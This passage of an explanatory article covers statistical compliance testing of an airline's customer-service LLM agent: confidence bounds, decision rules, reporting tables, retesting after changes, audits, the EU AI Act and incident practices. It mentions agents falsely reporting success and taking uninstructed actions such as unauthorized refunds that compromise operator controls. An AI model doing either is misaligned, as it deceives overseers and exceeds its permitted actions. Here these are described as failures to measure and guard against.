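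If the aim is a low bound, running 300 different cases once each is therefore better than running 50 cases six times each. But 300 cases made from the same template, with only the names changed, may be almost as closely related as repeated runs. Repeated runs are still useful for finding cases where the agent is inconsistent.

Different tasks can also share a cause of failure, such as a slow payment system on the day of the test. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) suggests comparing the observed pass^k with pᵏ. A much higher observed value is a sign that the runs are not independent. The airline can reduce the problem by spreading its runs over several days.

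### Accuracy on the test set and on other cases

A tester can know exactly how an agent behaves on 50 tasks and still know little about how it will behave with other customers. NIST's report AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. NIST's February 2026 post *New Report* defines the first as performance on the questions in the test set and the second as performance on the larger population of similar questions.

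The airline can use benchmark accuracy to check whether a new version of the agent does worse than the old one on the same cases. To decide whether to let the agent serve real customers, the airline needs generalized accuracy. The two estimates may be almost the same, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it includes the uncertainty from sampling the test questions. NIST found pairs of models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

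The report also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. The mixed models often gave narrower intervals when tested on results from 22 language models. They require more assumptions about the data, some of which the tester can check. The simpler method is probably enough for the airline's first release.

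Neither method can repair an unrepresentative test set. Suppose 2% of real customers insist after a refusal, and the agent breaks R3 with 5% of them but with only 0.1% of the others. Its overall breach rate is then

0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.2%

A test in which half of the customers insist would show about 2.6%. That figure is useful for finding faults but does not describe the live service. The airline should report the two groups separately and combine their results only with weights from real conversations.

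### A decision rule

The airline has to choose its limits before it sees the results. For mandatory requirements, a sensible rule asks for no observed breach and a low enough bound. For recommended ones, the airline sets a minimum rate:

| Requirement | Pass | Fail | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | No breach, and the upper bound is within the limit | At least one confirmed breach | No breach, but too few runs or too little evidence |
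| Recommended | The whole interval is above the minimum | The whole interval is below it | The interval includes the minimum |

Suppose the airline recommends that the agent summarize every change at the end of a conversation, and sets a minimum rate of 90%. If the agent does so in 285 of 300 independent runs, the rate is 95% and the 95% confidence interval runs from 91.9% to 96.9%, so the agent passes. If the minimum were 95%, the verdict for the same runs would be unknown.

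The strict rule for mandatory requirements gives developers who want a pass a reason to test less. An agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of passing a test with 300 runs, but only a 5% chance with 3,000. The stated limit counteracts this, because a low limit requires many runs.

A language model may not be able to meet a standard of zero breaches, so the airline could decide that one wrong cancellation in 3,000 is acceptable, particularly if staff used to make more mistakes. It should then record an accepted exception, with the name of whoever accepted it, and not report that the agent complied. A double refund and a missing summary should also have different limits, because they do different amounts of harm to the airline and its customers.

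A person should confirm any breach that only an LLM judge reported. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of compliant runs will raise about six false alarms in 300 such runs, so without this check the airline would reject almost every agent.

### What the report contains

A reader of the report should be able to tell which agent the airline tested and what it left untested. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a minimal record that includes the task, trial, versions, budget and outcome, along with the model, instructions, tools, memory and recovery settings. The airline should also record the versions of the policy, the simulated customer, the scoring code and any judge.

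The core of the report is a table of requirements. In this invented example, every run is a different case and the airline's limit for mandatory rules is 1%:

| Requirement | Runs that could break it | Breaches | Unknown runs | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3.1: no cancellation of old inflexible tickets | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1.0% | Pass |
| R4.1: the customer replies before the write | 300 | 2 | 0 | 2.1% | Fail |
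| R5: one refund after a lost acknowledgement | 60 | 0 | 0 | 4.9% | Unknown |
| R6: no false report of success | 300 | 0 | 6 | 1.0% to 3.9% | Unknown |
| R3.3: flexible tickets after departure | None | None | None | None | Excluded until the airline decides |

The range for R6 reflects its six unknown runs. R5 needs about 240 more clean runs. An overall score would hide all of this. For example, if the airline averaged the breach rates, the failure on R4.1 would almost disappear.

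*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also measures coverage as the share of required checks that ran in time, and recommends reporting it for each type of requirement. Suppose the test harness should check 1,000 confirmations and 20 handovers. If it checks all the confirmations but none of the handovers, overall coverage is still 98%. Coverage also does not show whether the checks that ran were correct.

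A report should give reasons for any exclusions. Princeton's airline page, for example, covers only 26 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks and explains that the others had problems such as wrong expected answers or requests for flights on past dates. The airline should also state how many runs it planned and how many it completed. *SOCpilot* (2026), a study of policy compliance in cybersecurity work, reports completing all 800 planned model runs with no execution failures. It limits its conclusions to the configurations it tested and makes no claim about other organizations.

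Official guidance on such reports is still developing. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models and agent systems, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing tests, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document published in July, excludes agent evaluations and refers readers to AI 800-2 and other sources.

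Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft pays too little attention to reliability. The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times, report how results vary between runs, and describe the worst failures as well as the average. In their review of τ-bench transcripts, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. For the airline, this is a good reason to give R5 its own row.

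### What to test again after a change

The verdict applies to one configuration. SOCpilot fixes the rules, prompts, model identifiers and main measures in a manifest and treats any change as a separate evaluation. This is the safest approach, but repeating every test after correcting a spelling mistake in a tool description would be expensive. The airline can choose tests according to what the change could affect:

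| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | All requirements, with a new sample to calibrate the judge |
| New instructions or policy | The changed requirements, plus a sample of all the others |
| Changed tool or schema | Validation, reference solutions, error tests and every requirement that uses the tool |
| Changed retries, memory or message limits in the agent harness | Error tests, records, and all rules on the order of events |
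| Changed scoring code or judge | Known-answer controls, then rescoring of the stored runs |

A change to the agent's instructions needs the wider sample because changing a sentence about refunds may also affect how the agent asks for confirmation. If the sample reveals an unexpected difference, the airline should repeat the full test. The 300 clean runs of the old version do not count towards the bound for the new one unless the airline can show that the change could not affect the requirement those runs tested.

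A system still needs these tests even if it scores better on others. The Princeton researchers found that accuracy had risen steadily across 14 models, while reliability had improved only slightly.

A model provider may also update a model without changing its name, so the airline should request a fixed version where possible and run a small test regularly. Thirty varied runs a week have a 96% chance of revealing a fault that affects 10% of conversations, but only a 26% chance if it affects 1%. The weekly test can detect a sudden collapse, but it is far too small to renew the verdict.

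### Who checks the result

The agent's developers know it best and can run most of the tests. They also have a reason to stop when the results look good, so somebody else should set the limits and approve the exclusions. An independent auditor can write cases the developers have never seen. NIST takes a similar precaution by testing models on sequestered data in a testbed programme it launched in July 2026, according to Executive Gov.

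The auditor can also recheck the airline's verdicts. If the auditor draws 60 passed runs at random and finds that all 60 deserved to pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the airline's passes are false. The auditor can't say this after seeing only runs the airline selected. The check also requires complete records and an auditor who is free to report a failure.

### Duties on the agent and duties on the model

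The law treats a company that supplies an agent differently from one that develops the underlying model. Under the EU AI Act, the strictest duties on AI systems depend on their use. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes the position in November 2026, after an amendment that entered into force on 27 July:

| Who or what | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that interact with people | Inform users that they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
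| High-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment, credit and education | Requirements for high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | The same | From 2 August 2028 |
| Developers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content | Since 2 August 2025 |

The later dates for high-risk systems are fixed, so the airline should not expect another delay if technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

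An agent that cancels airline tickets does not appear to fall within the high-risk areas that Legal 500 mentions, although the airline's lawyers would have to confirm this. It must still tell customers that they are talking to an AI system. If the airline used an agent to select job applicants, the high-risk requirements would apply.

As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12), and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 19). Before putting a system on the market, a provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. For most of the listed areas, the provider carries out this assessment itself (Article 43), and a good compliance report would supply much of the evidence. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so the list of changes above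 would matter legally as well as technically.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore use an old recruitment agent for some time without meeting the high-risk requirements. The absence of a legal duty is not evidence that the agent complies with its specification.

The model developer's documents also cannot replace the airline's tests, because they describe a model that many companies use and cannot show whether the airline's own instructions and tools lead to a second refund. The Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026, but that power does not determine who is responsible for a wrong cancellation.

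Much of the relevant guidance in the United States is voluntary. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord places no duty on the airline, but state law may. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would have created an enrolment system for AI auditors. The airline's lawyers should check the current text and status of that bill and of Illinois SB 315, another state AI bill.

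NIST's work is closer to the airline's needs. According to Executive Gov, its AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026, supports industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for testing many kinds of AI system, including agents.

### When an incident reopens the verdict

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during agent training and evaluation. According to National Law Review, the practices are mainly for organizations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, but companies that deploy agents can use them too.

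The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Its examples include an unauthorized payment, so a large refund the agent makes on its own initiative could qualify. If an attacker tricks the agent into paying, the action counts as instructed under this definition and the payment is not primarily a control incident, though it would still break the airline's rules. The document's "near-misses" are events that almost became incidents, unlike the near misses in a compliance test.

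The agencies recommend keeping timestamped, tamper-resistant logs that include rejected tool calls, and having people verify the important facts. Before restarting an agent, its operator should confirm that the monitors, permissions and shutdown mechanism work. The operator should also test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

If the airline's agent pays a customer twice in the live service, the airline can replay the same lost acknowledgement against the repaired `issue_refund`. A successful replay shows that the repair handles this case, but the verdict on R5 returns to "unknown" until the airline has tested enough other delayed and failed refunds to support its stated limit.
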